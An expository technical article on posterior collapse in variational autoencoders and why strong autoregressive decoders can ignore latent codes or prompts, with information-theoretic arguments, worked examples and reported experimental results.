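# Why strong autoregressive decoders learn to ignore their conditioning inputs

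## What it means for a decoder to ignore its input

An autoregressive decoder is a model that produces a sequence one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the ones before it. Most large language models work this way, with tokens (words or fragments of words) as the pieces. The output should usually also depend on something besides its own earlier tokens, such as a question, an instruction, a retrieved document, a sentence to translate, or a list of numbers computed by another network. These are called conditioning inputs. Sometimes the output hardly depends on them. Researchers first studied this closely in the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each data point into a code and rebuilds the data point from it. Its decoder can produce good sentences that have nothing to do with the code, a failure known as posterior collapse.

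People also say that a language model "ignores" its input when it breaks a rule in its instructions, or answers from memory despite having the right document in its context. This may or may not be the same failure, and comparing the two requires definitions.

### Next-token prediction and the prefix

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order:

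p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". The prefix is the sequence of tokens before the one the model is predicting. With a conditioning input c, every factor also depends on c and becomes p(xₜ | prefix, c).

This way of splitting up the probability is exact for any distribution over texts. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) therefore conclude in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that a large enough network that reads the entire prefix might model the data without relying on any code at all. A decoder is strong if it comes close to this. The prefix helps more at some positions than at others. When a translation into English has reached "The United", only the source sentence can determine whether "States", "Kingdom" or "Nations" comes next. After "The United States of", the next word is nearly certain whatever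 the source.

Training normally uses teacher forcing, in which the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens from the training text at each position, not the ones it would have produced. In use, it has to continue from its own tokens, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how one early mistake can then lead to a series of errors. For conditioning inputs, it matters more that teacher forcing supplies part of the right answer, so the prefix soon contains information that the decoder could otherwise have got only from the input.

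### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder represents a data point x, such as a sentence, with a code z, a vector of perhaps 32 numbers. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, build the model from a prior, a decoder and an encoder. The prior p(z) is a distribution over codes that does not depend on x, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. The decoder p(x | z) turns a code into a distribution over sentences. To generate a sentence, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

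Scoring an existing sentence is harder. Its exact probability is an average of p(x | z) over every possible code, which nobody can compute for a neural decoder. So a second network, the encoder q(z | x), reads the sentence and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension, as an estimate of which codes could have produced it. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

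E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | x). The first term is reconstruction, the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence. For an autoregressive decoder, this is the sum over tokens of log p(xₜ | prefix, z), so the decoder is given both the code and the correct earlier words. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. For the bell curves above, it equals the sum over dimensions of ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). A dimension adds zero to this sum for every sentence only if the encoder always outputs μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for that dimension, regardless of the sentence.

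The training objective therefore penalizes information in the code. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this penalty stops the encoder from becoming deterministic and keeps the codes spread over the region that the prior covers. Without it, a code drawn from the prior could fall outside the region the decoder was trained on.

The ELBO is a lower bound because of an identity that Kingma and Welling derive:

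log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The new quantity, p(z | x), is the model's posterior, the distribution over codes given the sentence, computed from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule. The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), because the gap between them is the divergence of the encoder's distribution from this posterior, and a divergence is never negative. Each sentence therefore has two distributions over codes, the model's posterior and the encoder's output.

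### Posterior collapse

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, define collapse as a local optimum of training, a point that small changes cannot improve, at which

q(z | x) = p(z | x) = p(z) for every x.

Bowman and colleagues gave the first detailed report of posterior collapse in text models in 2016. Junxian He and colleagues divide it into two conditions. In model collapse, the model's posterior equals the prior, p(z | x) = p(z). In inference collapse, the encoder's output equals the prior, q(z | x) = p(z). They use both terms for states in the middle of training, and either can occur without the other.

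Model collapse, in which the model's own posterior equals the prior, is the kind that concerns the decoder. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that it occurs exactly when the probability of the data is the same for every code z. This follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior p(z | x) proportional to p(z) · p(x | z). If p(x | z) is the same for all z, the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, p(x | z) cannot vary with z. Inference collapse does not imply that the decoder ignores the code. An encoder that can express only a narrow family of distributions may match the prior even though the model's posterior does not, and the decoder would then still respond to an informative code if it received one.

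Exact equality with the prior is rare in trained networks, so *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) uses a tolerance: a model is ε-collapsed if the encoder's output lies within a distance ε of the prior for every data point. A looser version applies the same condition to the model's posterior, and only for a fraction 1 − δ of the data. A report that a model "collapsed" therefore usually depends on a chosen threshold. The problem is still current. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) lists it as the well-known difficulty of latent codes for text, and *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes another explanation and fix.

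### Measures of use

The commonest measure is the rate R, the average over the data of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)). Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, relate it to the mutual information I, which is how much the encoder's code reveals about the data point:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

H is the entropy of the data, a constant that is unknown for real text. D, the distortion, is the reconstruction term with its sign reversed. The average ELBO is −(D + R), so two models can have nearly equal ELBOs but very different rates. On images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture with slightly different weights on the KL term. One run reached an ELBO of −80.3 with a rate of 6.2 nats, and its reconstructions kept the identity of the digit. Another reached −80.6 with a rate of 0.0004 nats and reconstructed an 8 as a 3.

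A rate of zero means the code carries no information about the input, but a positive rate doesn't guarantee that it carries any. Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 3 and σ² = 1 in a single dimension for every sentence. The formula above gives a rate of 4.5 nats, yet the mutual information is zero because all sentences share one distribution over codes. In general, the rate R equals I + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where I is the mutual information and q(z) is the encoder's output averaged over the dataset, so part of the rate may be a mismatch between q(z) and the prior p(z). He et al. trained a model on Yahoo text with the KL term at a fifth of its normal weight and measured a rate of 19.1 nats but a mutual information of only 3.3. They note that their estimate of mutual information is biased, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

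Mutual information under the encoder can also be positive when the decoder ignores the code. Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 3 for questions and μ = −3 for statements, so the code z carries information about the sentence type. If the decoder's weights on z are all zero, its predictions are the same for both types. The definitions of R and I don't involve the decoder, so Alemi and colleagues define a second mutual information for the opposite direction. It measures how much the decoder's output reveals about a code drawn from the prior.

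In ordinary training, a code that the decoder ignores adds to the rate without improving reconstruction, so the optimiser should eventually drive the rate to zero. A rate that stays positive to the end of training is therefore fair evidence that the decoder uses the code. This evidence is weaker when the objective penalises the rate less heavily or leaves part of it unpenalised, as several remedies for collapse do.

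The number of active units, like the rate, doesn't test whether the decoder uses the code. A unit is one dimension of the code, and it counts as active if the encoder's mean for it varies across the data with a variance above 0.01. *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (Pelsmaeker and Aziz, 2019) also reports an accuracy gap, which does test the decoder. The decoder predicts each next word from the correct prefix twice, once with a code that the encoder drew for that sentence and once with a code from the prior, and the gap is the difference in accuracy. Their untreated model of newspaper text had a rate of zero, no active units and no gap. When they always took the most likely next word, it produced the same sentence about a company's expected net income for every code. A version held to a rate of 5 nats had 13 active units and a gap of 6.2 points.

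A prompt has no encoder or prior, so it has no rate, but the decoder's side of the test still applies. One can hold the prefix fixed, replace the prompt with another of the same kind or remove it, and measure how far the predictions move. Replacing the prompt is usually cleaner, because removing an instruction also changes the prompt's length and shape. It also helps to compare probabilities rather than finished texts, since the most likely word can stay the same while its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6. In their version of the test for codes, Pelsmaeker and Aziz add a useful control by subtracting the difference that two codes for the same sentence would make.

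### Three things that "ignoring" can mean

Sometimes an input is redundant because the prefix already provides the same information. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer in French, and the chatbot has written three sentences of French. Deleting the request now would barely change the fourth sentence, so ignoring it does no harm. Conditional information gain measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about the next token once the prefix and the other inputs are known. For the request for French, it is large at the first word and close to zero by the fourth sentence.

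In other cases the input would help, but the model never learned to use it. Imagine a model trained on rail itineraries. Each prompt gives a map of the lines, a starting station where many lines meet, and a destination at the end of one of them. Once the first stop is known, each later stop is the next one along the line, so the model needs the destination only to predict the first stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, study a graph of this shape. They argue that teacher forcing lets the model fit the later steps by a shortcut, which leaves too little training signal for the first, harder step. The model still uses the map, but it doesn't learn to use the destination.

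The swap test cannot distinguish an input the decoder hasn't learned to use from a redundant one, because the predictions stay the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points drawn from two clusters and a model whose code picks one of two clusters. The model can assign one cluster to each code value, or it can fit the data equally well by making both values represent the whole dataset, which leaves the code unused. If the points come from a single cluster, the code is also unused, but because there is nothing for it to distinguish. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence that the input is useful. That evidence can come from a task whose answer depends on the input by construction, or from another model or a person that predicts better with the input than without it. Failing to find such a predictor is weaker evidence that the input is redundant, since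 the other model may also have failed to learn to use it.

A decoder can also take account of an input and still fail to follow it. A chatbot asked for a paragraph without the letter "e" may try, then slip. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorts 5,267 failures on tasks of this kind, from 15 models. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, the model used the forbidden letter while restating the rule. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals whose explanation contained the letter. A program that counts letters marks all of these as disobedience, but a model that had taken no notice of the rule would be unlikely to write them. The counts don't show why the models broke the rule. The cause could be a strong tendency to use common words, or difficulty keeping track of letters.

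The swap test does help here. If adding the rule makes words with "e" less likely, but not unlikely enough, the rule is affecting the model's predictions but something else outweighs it. If the predictions don't change at all, the remaining option is to look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from the model's internal activations. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead. Its probes predicted which of five ingredients the model would leave out, based on the model's state at the end of a prompt about a dish. Every probe beat a baseline of 65.0 percent, but that baseline was too easy. The best probe reached 83.8 percent, only 6.4 points above a stricter baseline, and the gain came mostly from soy sauce and sugar. Asking the model which ingredients it would avoid gave more accurate answers than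 any of the probes. Even a clear success with a probe would show only that the information is present, not that it affects the output.

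## When leaving a latent code unused is the best solution

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argue in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that posterior collapse would remain even if training always found the best solution. Treating the variational autoencoder as a way to compress data, they conclude that if the decoder is strong enough and the encoder even slightly imprecise, the model with the highest ELBO leaves its code unused. Early papers on text models mostly attributed collapse to training instead. Early in training, the encoder's output carries little information about the sentence, so the easiest way to raise the ELBO is to match the encoder's distribution to the prior, which removes the KL penalty for using the code.

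### What it costs to send a code

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a sentence x, and both sender and receiver have the prior, the encoder and the decoder. An ideal compression scheme spends −log p nats on a message of probability p, so the result of a fair coin flip costs log 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit. The sender can transmit x in two parts: first a code z, drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | x), and then the sentence given that code. The average cost is

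E[−log p(z) − log p(x | z)]

This scheme wastes the random choice of z, which the sender could use to carry a second message. Suppose the sender has a second file, already compressed so that its bits look like coin flips, and uses those bits to choose z. The receiver decodes z, then x, and then runs the encoder on x to recover q(z | x). From this distribution and z, the receiver can work out which bits of the second file the sender used. The method is called bits-back coding because the receiver gets these bits back without their adding to the length of the message.

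For example, suppose the prior makes four codes equally likely, and for one sentence the encoder chooses between two of them with equal probability. Sending the code takes log 4 = 1.39 nats. The choice between the two codes carries log 2 = 0.69 nats of the second file, so the net length is 0.69 nats. This is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

In general, the receiver gets back the entropy of the encoder's distribution, −E[log q(z | x)]. Subtracting it gives the true cost:

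E[log q(z | x) − log p(z) − log p(x | z)] = −ELBO(x)

Maximising the ELBO is therefore the same as minimising the length of the message. The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the model's posterior, so the cost also equals

−log p(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Averaged over the data, the first term is at least H, the entropy of the data. The average loss of a model that uses its code is therefore at least H plus the average mismatch between the encoder and the model's posterior.

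Suppose a decoder can model the data perfectly from the prefix alone. If it ignores the code, the model's posterior equals the prior, and the encoder can easily match it by outputting the prior for every sentence. The mismatch is then zero and the total is H, the lowest any model can achieve. A model that uses the code can equal this total if its encoder matches the posterior exactly, and otherwise does worse.

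Real decoders are imperfect, so using a code can be the better solution. This happens when the code raises the average log p(x) by more than the mismatch it introduces. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the decoder models whatever it can locally, without the code, and only the remainder goes into the code. They use this division to control what information the code holds, for instance by limiting an image decoder to a small window of nearby pixels. They also note that this describes the optimum, so it predicts a trained model's behaviour only if training gets close to that optimum.

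### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains only the strings "aaaa" and "bbbb", equally often. Its entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per string, which is the lowest average loss any model can achieve.

Without a code, a decoder that treats the four tokens as independent has to give each letter a probability of one half at every position, for a total loss of 4 × 0.69 = 2.77 nats. A two-valued code that identifies the string reduces the total to 0.69 nats, all of it for the code. An autoregressive decoder reaches 0.69 nats without a code, because only the first letter is uncertain and the prefix determines the rest. Adding the two-valued code would move the 0.69 nats from the first letter to the code and leave the total unchanged.

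The encoder for the two-valued code is exact, because each string has one correct code and the encoder always picks it. The usual code is a number with a bell-curve prior, and an exact encoder is harder to achieve with it. Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 0.9 for "aaaa" and μ = −0.9 for "bbbb", with σ² = 0.19 for both. The two curves overlap slightly, so the code occasionally points to the wrong string. The table gives the loss in nats when each decoder uses its code as well as possible.

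| Decoder | Code | Cost of code | Cost of letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | None | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Independent tokens | Two-valued | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent tokens | Bell-curve | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| Autoregressive | None | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Autoregressive | Two-valued | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Autoregressive | Bell-curve | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The independent decoder should use even the imprecise code, because doing so cuts its loss from 2.77 to 1.04 nats. The same code raises the autoregressive decoder's loss by 0.19 nats, so the best solution for that decoder is to leave the code unused.

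The extra 0.19 nats come from the shape of the code's distribution. Averaged over the two strings, the encoder's output has two humps, whereas the prior has one. Since R = I + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) and D is at least H − I, the total cost D + R is at least

H + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

for any decoder. A bell-curve encoder trained on a finite dataset cannot bring the last term to zero while using the code, because an average of finitely many different bell curves is never exactly a bell curve. A more flexible prior or encoder can shrink it. Chen and colleagues propose such a prior, but they also expected the mismatch to persist in most practical models.

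The penalty for the mismatch depends on how much information the code carries. If the encoder outputs μ = ±0.5 with σ² = 0.75, the code carries only about 0.14 nats about the string, and the penalty is less than a thousandth of a nat. The objective is therefore almost flat near the collapsed state. With exact inference it is completely flat, so using the code and ignoring it score equally well.

### Equal scores, different rates

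Alemi and colleagues' framework, which plots distortion (D) against rate (R), shows this flatness. If the encoder, decoder and prior are all flexible enough, the best achievable models lie on the straight line D = H − R. The line runs from zero rate, where the decoder models the data without the code, to zero distortion, where the code contains everything needed to reconstruct the data. Every point on it has the same total, D + R = H, and therefore the same ELBO. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculus of variations to reach the same result, finding that with unrestricted encoders and decoders the ELBO has many equally good optima, including collapse.

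Alemi and colleagues tested this on data generated from a hidden variable with two values, one of which came up 70 percent of the time. Each noisy observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden value. Their model was flexible enough to fit the data perfectly with or without its code. When they trained it on the ELBO, it reproduced the distribution of the data, but the rate was 0.0002 nats and the code showed no trace of the two groups. They then trained the same model to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which penalises any departure from a rate of 0.5 nats. It fitted the data just as well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and recovered the two groups in nearly the right proportions. They chose the target of 0.5 because they knew how the data had been generated, and no one has that knowledge for real text.

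The ELBO runs ended with rates near zero from dozens of random starting points. If the objective were exactly flat, one might expect the rates to scatter. Something must have favoured rates near zero, such as a small mismatch in the encoder or the path that training took, but the experiment doesn't show which. *λ-VAE* offers an explanation based on the training path. The KL term pushes each encoder variance towards 1, and if the opposing push from reconstruction fades faster as the variance approaches 1, the collapsed state is the only stable one. The proof assumes this faster fading, and the paper attributes it to autoregressive decoders without deriving it from their structure.

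With real images, the total of rate and distortion rises at high rates. The two runs on handwritten digits with nearly equal ELBOs, one of which ignored its code, each had a total of about 80 nats. When Alemi and colleagues cut the weight on the KL term to 0.15, the same architecture reached a rate of 120.3 nats and a distortion of 8.1, for a total of 128. At a weight of 0.1, the total was 161, and the reconstructions were nearly perfect but images generated from the prior were poor. Alemi and colleagues suspect that their priors were too simple to match what the encoder produced at high rates. This fits the coding argument, in which a faint code adds almost nothing to the total but a detailed one can add a great deal.

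Their results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, show how wide the flat region can be. Fourteen models came within about 0.8 nats of the best total loss, 90.37, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. *λ-VAE* reports a similar result for two image models with autoregressive decoders, which scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension although one decoder was 6.2 times as sensitive to the code as the other. These scores are further apart than they look, because a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 0.024 bits per dimension comes to about 74 bits per image.

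### Collapse without a strong decoder

Strong decoders cannot be the whole explanation, because codes also collapse in models whose decoders are very weak. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, study a variational autoencoder in which both encoder and decoder are linear. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix W, adds a constant b, and assumes independent noise of variance s² in every coordinate:

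p(x | z) = N(Wz + b, s²I)

Each column of W is the pattern that one dimension of the code adds to the output. If a column is all zeros, the decoder ignores that dimension. This model is probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard method with exact formulas for the likelihood and the posterior.

The noise variance s² determines which latent dimensions the model uses. Suppose the data have variance λ along some direction. The best column for that direction has squared length λ − s² if λ exceeds s², and is zero if λ is below s². For instance, with λ = 4 and s² fixed at 10, the noise already allows for more variation than the data contain, so using a code dimension for that direction would only lower the likelihood. When training can also adjust s², the collapsed points generally stop being local maxima, because lowering s² improves the fit and allows another column to be nonzero.

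The main theorem of Lucas and colleagues is that, in this model, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood, so replacing it with the exact likelihood would not remove any. The proof has two cases. If the columns of W are at right angles, the encoder can match the model's posterior exactly, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood at a stationary point. If they are not, a small rotation of W leaves the likelihood unchanged but lets the encoder fit the posterior more closely. This raises the ELBO, so the point was not a maximum.

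The theorem assumes a linear encoder and decoder, Gaussian noise, and an encoder whose variances are the same for every data point. Lucas and colleagues note that it does not hold in general when the encoder is nonlinear, even if the decoder is linear. They therefore tested deep networks experimentally, counting a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99 percent of the data.

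On handwritten digits, with 200 code dimensions, 90 percent of the dimensions collapsed when the noise variance was fixed at 10, 27 percent at 1, 3 percent at 0.1, and none at 0.01. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3 percent collapsed at a variance of 1 but 33 percent at 0.1. When the variance was learned on the digits, it ended between 1.18 and 1.32 whatever its starting value, yet the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23 to 74 percent. The run with the best ELBO had 48 percent collapsed, and the run with the fewest collapsed dimensions scored about 20 nats worse. Collapse in these networks therefore depends partly on where training starts, and less collapse does not mean a better fit.

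Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, give an exact condition for linear models, including ones that predict a separate output y from x. Let β be the weight on the KL term. For an autoencoder, the code dimension that would capture a direction with variance λ collapses at the global optimum exactly when

λ ≤ β · s²

The whole code collapses when this holds for the largest λ. Changing the prior's variance or letting the encoder learn its own variances doesn't alter the condition. From this they conclude that collapse is caused by the part of the KL term that penalises the encoder's means, which competes with the accuracy of the output. They also prove that, when the encoder's variance is fixed to match the prior's, the fully collapsed point is either the global optimum or a saddle point, from which some small change improves the objective. Full collapse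 in that model is therefore never a local optimum that isn't also global.

The condition also worked roughly for small nonlinear networks. For handwritten digits and a five-dimensional code, it predicted that dimensions would disappear as β passed 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The generated images became blurrier and more alike as β rose through these values, and the code collapsed completely at about 5. Wang and Ziyin point out that losing the weakest dimensions may even be useful, since it removes noise in the same way as some standard statistical methods.

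They disagree with Lucas and colleagues about whether learning the noise variance cures collapse. They show that total collapse can still happen for some datasets unless β is below 1. Suppose the data vary equally in every direction. The best noise variance then equals that common variance, and no column of W can improve the fit. The code collapses because the data have no structure for it to capture. The disagreement is narrow, because Lucas and colleagues had limited their claim to non-degenerate cases, which exclude data of this kind.

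Li and colleagues extend the threshold to decoders of any architecture, if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance. They perturb the encoder and decoder slightly around the collapsed state and find that it is stable when β · s² exceeds the data's largest variance along any direction. In their experiments, the code collapsed close to the predicted values of 1 for synthetic data, 23.78 for downsized greyscale photographs, and 22.15 for pictures of clothing with a convolutional network. The derivation treats the data as Gaussian and shows only that collapse is stable against small changes, so a nonlinear model could still have a better solution, further from the collapsed state, that uses the code.

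None of these thresholds carries over directly to text, because a language decoder outputs token probabilities and has no noise variance to set. The thresholds also depend on all the variation that coordinates share, including what a prefix would reveal. For example, if "a" is written as 1 and "b" as −1, the strings "aaaa" and "bbbb" have a variance of 4 along the direction in which all four positions move together. A linear decoder that sees no prefix will use a code for that direction whenever its noise variance is below 4. An autoregressive decoder can predict the last three letters from the first, so the code can help it predict only the first letter.

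The linear results and the coding argument describe different ways of losing a code. In the linear case, the noise absorbs the variation, and the decoder gives up accuracy that a code could have provided. With a strong autoregressive decoder, the prefix supplies the information the code would have carried, so nothing is lost. Lucas and colleagues show that collapse can occur without a strong decoder, which leaves open whether a strong decoder is sufficient to cause it. Their theorem also does not contradict the role that Chen and colleagues give to encoder mismatch, because a linear encoder can match its posterior exactly at the optimum, leaving no mismatch.

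### Codes that the data cannot identify

Yixin Wang and colleagues give the most general account. They call a code non-identifiable when the data are equally probable under every value of the code, and this is their condition for model collapse. Their theorem holds for any kind of decoder, but only with respect to a given dataset and setting of the model's parameters. It concerns the exact posterior, so it does not cover inference collapse.

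"Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability" concludes that collapse is mainly a problem of the model and the data, not of inference or optimisation. Its theorem supports only part of this conclusion. The theorem shows that collapse can happen without a neural network or an approximate encoder, and the paper confirms this by sampling from the exact posterior of a small linear model. That posterior moved towards the prior as the noise grew. But non-identifiability and collapse are equivalent by Bayes' rule, so the theorem can't explain why training should end at parameters where both hold. When several settings fit the data equally well and only some of them collapse, the explanation has to come from something else, for example the penalty for encoder mismatch or the course of training.

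The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. If different codes always give different output distributions, exact collapse is impossible. Wang and colleagues built such decoders from networks that are one-to-one by construction. In their text model, the network takes the code together with a summary of the prefix. On Yahoo text, the ordinary model had a rate of zero and a log-likelihood of −519.7 per text, while the one-to-one model had a rate of 7.2 nats and a log-likelihood of −519.5. The coding argument predicts this near-equal fit for a strong decoder, whether or not the code carries information. However, the estimated mutual information was only 1.1 nats, so most of the rate was not information about the text. Training the one-to-one model also takes considerably more computation, because it requires gradients of gradients.

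A one-to-one decoder rules out exact collapse, but its predictions may still barely change with the code. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* imposes a stronger condition: the distance between the outputs for two codes must be at least a set multiple of the distance between the codes. It proves that raising this multiple never brings the posterior closer to the prior. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, tested this method on pictures of clothing. As the multiple rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the rate went from 49.5 to 67.4 nats, but the estimated mutual information stayed at 3.92. Every method in that comparison scored between 3.77 and 3.99, so the estimator may have reached its ceiling.

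*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects collapse to an older problem in statistics. A factor model explains many measurements, such as test scores, by a few hidden factors, but even when the model fits well, each person's position on those factors remains uncertain. Peeters sees posterior collapse as a reflection of this indeterminacy and expects collapse to become more likely with each layer of a deep model. But indeterminacy is a weaker condition than collapse, because a posterior can leave a person's position uncertain and still be much narrower than the prior. In that case, the data have provided some information about the person's position.

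### Collapse for only some data points

Most of these results describe a code, or one of its dimensions, over a whole dataset. The rate is also an average, so a rate of 1 nat could mean 1 nat for every sentence, or 10 nats for a tenth of the sentences and none for the rest. The second case is quite possible, because Bayes' rule applies to each sentence separately, and a decoder can ignore the code for one sentence while relying heavily on it for others. The coding argument suggests that the code would go unused for sentences that the decoder already predicts as well from the prefix alone as it could with the code.

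Song and colleagues argue that a single threshold for collapse misjudges both inputs that need little information from the code and inputs that need much more. They replace it with a threshold ε(x) that depends on the input. Their formal definition only partly achieves this, because it gives ε(x) the same value at every point of the dataset and lets it fall only for inputs further away. It also calls a model collapsed only if every input meets the condition, so a model that ignores its code for half of the data would not count.

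Their theorem gives a guarantee for individual points. It assumes a smooth decoder with Gaussian noise of variance s² and an input that the decoder can reproduce exactly from some code. Near that code, any small change must alter the output by at least κ times its size. The posterior is then approximately a bell curve, and its divergence from the prior is at least

(C / 2) · log(1 + κ² / s²)

where C is the number of code dimensions. The bound can be large for one input and small for another, since κ depends on the region of the code. To keep κ away from zero, they add a penalty that makes the encoder recover a code from the decoder's output. On the pictures of clothing, this raised the share of active dimensions from 13 to 41 percent and the average KL divergence from 7.1 to 12.4 nats. Those figures are again averages over the dataset, so they don't reveal whether the inputs with the least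 informative codes improved.

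## What the theory implies for inputs that are given, such as prompts

In the coding argument, the sender has to transmit the latent code along with the sentence, so a code is worth using only if it shortens the encoding of the sentence by more bits than the code itself takes up. A prompt adds nothing to the message length, because the receiver already has it. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the question is in the context before the first token of the answer, and the training objective has no penalty for using it.

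In the earlier example, each string, "aaaa" or "bbbb", could come with a prompt that gives its letter. An autoregressive decoder that ignored the prompt would still lose 0.69 nats on the first letter, but one that used it would lose nothing. Using the prompt therefore removes those 0.69 nats from the total loss, whereas a latent code could only move them from the letter to the code.

### Which premises hold for a prompt

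Chen and colleagues need several premises to show that the best model leaves its code unused. Most of them are false of a prompt.

| Premise | Latent code | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to infer the input | Yes, from the output itself | No, the user or the dataset supplies it |
| The objective charges for the input's information | Yes, through the KL term | No |
| An imprecise encoder adds to the loss | Yes, by its mismatch with the posterior | No, there is no posterior to match |
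| The decoder can model the outputs without the input | Often, if it is strong | Often, but using the input still lowers the loss |

A strong decoder that models a collection of answers perfectly without seeing the prompts can still lower its loss by reading them. Without the prompts, its average loss is H(X), the entropy of the answers. A decoder that also reads the prompt C can reach H(X | C), the entropy of the answers given the prompt, which is lower by the mutual information I(C; X). With a latent code, a decoder cannot do better than H(X), whether or not it reads the code.

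A prompt also has no prior, so the pull towards the prior that Wang and Ziyin blame for collapse in linear models is absent.

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if a model's summary of its context omits something that changes the next-token distribution, every predictor that relies only on the summary has a strictly higher loss than the best predictor with the full context. The smallest possible excess is the expected KL divergence between the best predictions with and without the missing information. Omitting information that never changes the next-token distribution does not raise the loss.

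This theorem compares the best possible predictors. A small network may do better to use its limited capacity for something other than the prompt, and with little data an extra input can lead to overfitting. The network's layers also have to learn to use the prompt. But the prompt's content is available from the first training step, while an encoder's output starts out nearly unrelated to the sentence.

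A variational autoencoder that ignores its code may have reached the optimum of its objective, but a language model that ignores a prompt has fallen short of the optimum if the prompt would have improved its predictions on the training data. Otherwise, ignoring the prompt is optimal for training, even if users later need the model to follow it.

### The gain at each token

The total gain from a prompt splits exactly over the tokens of the output, by the chain rule for mutual information:

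I(C; X) = I(C; X₁) + I(C; X₂ | X₁) + I(C; X₃ | X₁, X₂) + …

For a prompt c and a text x, writing log p(x | c) − log p(x) as a sum over tokens and averaging over the data gives one term per position. Each term is the conditional information gain at that position, which is the average KL divergence between the best prediction with the prompt and the best prediction without it, given the same prefix. If there are other inputs, every term is also conditioned on them. Two documents with identical content therefore each have zero gain given the other, even if predictions would be much worse with neither.

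Using the prompt can reduce the training loss by at most this sum, so the sum measures the incentive to learn to use the prompt. The strength of the training signal at a given moment also depends on what the network has learned so far.

The total information a prompt provides about the output cannot exceed the prompt's entropy, H(C), however long the output is. A one-bit instruction before a 1,000-token answer therefore provides at most 0.001 bits per token on average. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar bound for sequences in general. If the past and future of a sequence share I bits of information, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens loses at most I/ℓ bits per token, on average, compared with one that sees the entire past. The proof applies the chain rule to a block of ℓ tokens. When the short-window predictor does badly,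 the token it failed to predict carries information about the past outside the window, and stays in the window for later predictions.

Sharan and colleagues consider this partly a negative result, because a model can score well on average while missing the long-range connections that matter most in a narrative. They suggest scoring models only at chosen positions, or giving more weight to less common words.

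### A one-bit instruction

Suppose an instruction asks for either a formal or an informal letter, equally often, so it carries one bit (0.69 nats). The first word of the letter is recognisably formal or informal, and it matches the instruction 90 percent of the time. The uncertainty that remains about the instruction after the first word is

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The gain at the first word is therefore 0.53 bits, and at most 0.47 bits remain for all later words together. If each later word independently matches the instruction 90 percent of the time, the second word has a gain of 0.21 bits and the third 0.12. That leaves 0.14 bits for the rest of the letter, however long it is.

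The remaining gain is also unevenly spread across letters, and the instruction is most useful when the text has already departed from it. Suppose instead that the second word always follows the instruction. A decoder that guesses the style from the first word alone loses 0.15 bits on the second word when the first word matches the instruction, and 3.32 bits when it does not. These mismatches occur in a tenth of the letters but account for 71 percent of the average loss.

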